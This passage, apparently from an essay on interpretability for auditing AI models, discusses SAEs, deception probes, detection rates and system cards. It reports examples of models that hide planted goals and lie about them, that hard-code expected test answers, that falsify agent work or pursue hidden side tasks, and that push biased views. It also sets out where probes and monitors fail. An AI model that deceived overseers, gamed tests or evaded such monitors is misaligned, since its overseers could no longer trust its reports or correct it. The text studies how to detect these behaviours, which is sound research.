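An SAE did help in one case. Some models argued against AI regulation when specific laws came up. For one of these models, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. The SAE's latents for AI governance and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, a model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. An audit can therefore fail even when the SAE's dictionary contains relevant latents.

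### Probes for deception

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a probe to detect it. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for deception in 2025, using pairs of instructions, one asking the model to be honest and the other to lie. Such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), so they may detect something broader than strategic deception.

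*Rift* (2026) shows how easily this can happen. Its probe was trained to detect lies about one subject, such as geography, and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to detect the game rather than the lies.

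Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, but a probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detects falsification by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained a falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If ten runs in 1,000 contained a falsification and each run had only one turn to check, the probe at the 2% setting would flag about six of the ten and about 20 of the other 990, so only about 22% of its alarms would be correct.

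The AgentDecept probe also can't show what the agent was planning. Gemini produced the runs, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processing the same text. The probe therefore uses GLM's activations to detect text that looks deceptive, which is useful for monitoring but provides no evidence about features in Gemini.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Telling FIBS*, that a probe can detect something the text doesn't reveal. Definitions of deception usually involve intent, which is hard to establish, so they looked instead for statements that a model believes to be false. In nearly all of the 163,016 transcripts in their training set, an earlier part of the conversation established the truth, so the labels didn't depend on guessing what a model believed. Their most elaborate probe was a small transformer that read activations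 from six layers and many tokens.

Two models denied having the same hidden goal. One was telling the truth and the other was lying, but their transcripts had the same form. A probe on the models' activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. An earlier study in 2026 had found probes ineffective in this setting. An auditor who took that result as evidence that the activations contained no sign of the lie would have been wrong.

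Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared probes with language models that read an agent's actions but not its reasoning. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". On one set of tasks with hidden side jobs, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best language model reached 0.977.

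A realist can take the hidden-goal result as good evidence for independence, since the activations differ in a way the words don't. It is weaker evidence for a *feature* for lying. The probe is flexible enough that it may do part of the computation itself, as the nonlinear probes for Othello did, and it need not rely on a single direction.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Probes need labelled examples, and many researchers hoped that SAEs would supply the relevant concepts without them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs could help detect prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safety training. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

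An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A single latent did much worse and couldn't even fit the training set. About 20 latents could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat text closed only about half the gap. Even a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction lost 0.04 to 0.05 of AUROC on the new prompts, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

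The inference from absence would fail in this real case, because the activations contained enough information to recognise harmful intent almost perfectly, but no latent stood for it. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts, or it may have one that the SAE didn't learn. A realist can accept either explanation, and in both cases an auditor who searched the labels for harmful intent would be misled.

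The SAE helped find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless set contained questions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* recounts that they had expected SAEs to help in several settings, but the apparent gains disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative method.

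Sam Marks, who led the hidden-objective audit, objected to the Google DeepMind team's conclusion. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar data, because relying on a few intelligible concepts may not improve a classifier. He is right that the test doesn't measure completeness directly. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, and that the team had changed its priorities because of many disappointing results, not just this one.

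The exchange ended with considerable agreement. Another participant said SAEs were similar to clustering algorithms and were not a way to discover a model's "true representational directions". Marks said he had always treated them that way. He thought people who had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety did need to revise their views substantially, but he had long doubted that exhaustive interpretability would be worth much more than vague interpretability.

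Marks sees more promise in removing latents. Suppose a classifier is meant to predict someone's profession from a biography but relies on gender, and the researcher has no data in which gender fails to predict profession. She can read the latents' labels and remove the latents related to gender. This requires correct labels and the claim of use, but not a complete dictionary, since she can accept an imperfect repair. In the experiment Marks had in mind, though, deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

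### Features in system cards

Developers now use these methods in their safety assessments. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and the tests it went through. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers the experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, both in scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving and in longer audit conversations. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE features among several "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

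Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of its methods, describes an SAE trained about two-thirds of the way through the model, with latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to estimate which latents mattered to the model's output. These estimates bear on whether the model uses the latents, but they are weaker evidence than an intervention. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 repeated this kind of analysis.

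Such latents are most useful for showing researchers where to look. If "avoiding suspicion" is active while the model edits a file, a researcher can read the edit and judge it directly. The card's readers learn much less when no alarming latent is active, for the reasons in the worked example. Calling the latents "practical tools" does not commit Anthropic to a view on whether they are the model's own units.

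### Whether validated prediction is enough

An instrumentalist would say an auditor doesn't need such a view. People trust a smoke alarm because it goes off when there is smoke and seldom otherwise, and they don't ask whether it has the correct concept of fire. An auditor can similarly measure how often a detector catches planted tendencies and how often it raises false alarms, without separate estimates for the dictionary, the label and the activity of the latent. If the audit catches 28 of 100 test models with a planted tendency, finding nothing in a new model lowers the probability that it has the tendency from 10% to 7.4%, whatever the latents are. Smith and colleagues likewise think a decent approximation could be enough to debug strange behaviour or detect a model that only pretends to be aligned.

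This is a good answer for models and behaviour like those in the tests. If a detector catches 20 planted tendencies out of 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 14% of such tendencies. But a tendency that arose by accident in a new model may differ from the planted ones. If the detection rate is 0.9 and the detector finds nothing, the probability that the model has the tendency falls from 10% to 1.1%. If the rate for the new tendency is really 0.2, the probability falls only to 8.2%. The auditor can't tell from the results on the test models which rate applies.

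Detection rates vary widely with the test model. In AuditBench, success averaged 51.3% across tools for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession. It averaged 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stricter training. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in medical models, found that a tool for reading activations revealed less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their original chat quality, and more about race bias in models that were more accurate on medical tasks. Nobody knows which of these test models most resembles a future model with a real problem. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

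The positions between realism and instrumentalism change what an auditor should look at. In the earlier example, two SAEs divide the same plane differently. An auditor who searches the second SAE's labels for apologies will find nothing, even for an activation that the first SAE's labels describe as an apology. A perspectival realist would convert one description into the other before concluding that they disagree. A structural realist would monitor where activations lie in the plane, which doesn't depend on the seed, but would then need labelled examples to find out what each part of the plane means. A pluralist would consult dictionaries of several sizes and treat an alarm from any of them as a lead, which would produce more false alarms.

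A realist can also give a reason to expect a measured detection rate to hold in new situations, which the rate alone does not provide. If a detector reads a variable that the network uses when it lies, the detector should work wherever the network uses that variable, including in situations nobody has tested. This argument requires the claim of use, but not uniqueness or completeness. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe mostly on simpler falsehoods, and it also worked on hidden goals. One would expect this result if such a variable exists, but they would need to intervene on the variable to show that the network uses it. Even then, the auditor would be assuming that the model uses the same variable for every kind of deception. A model can also mislead people with statements it believes to be true, which Hollinsworth and colleagues did not aim to detect.
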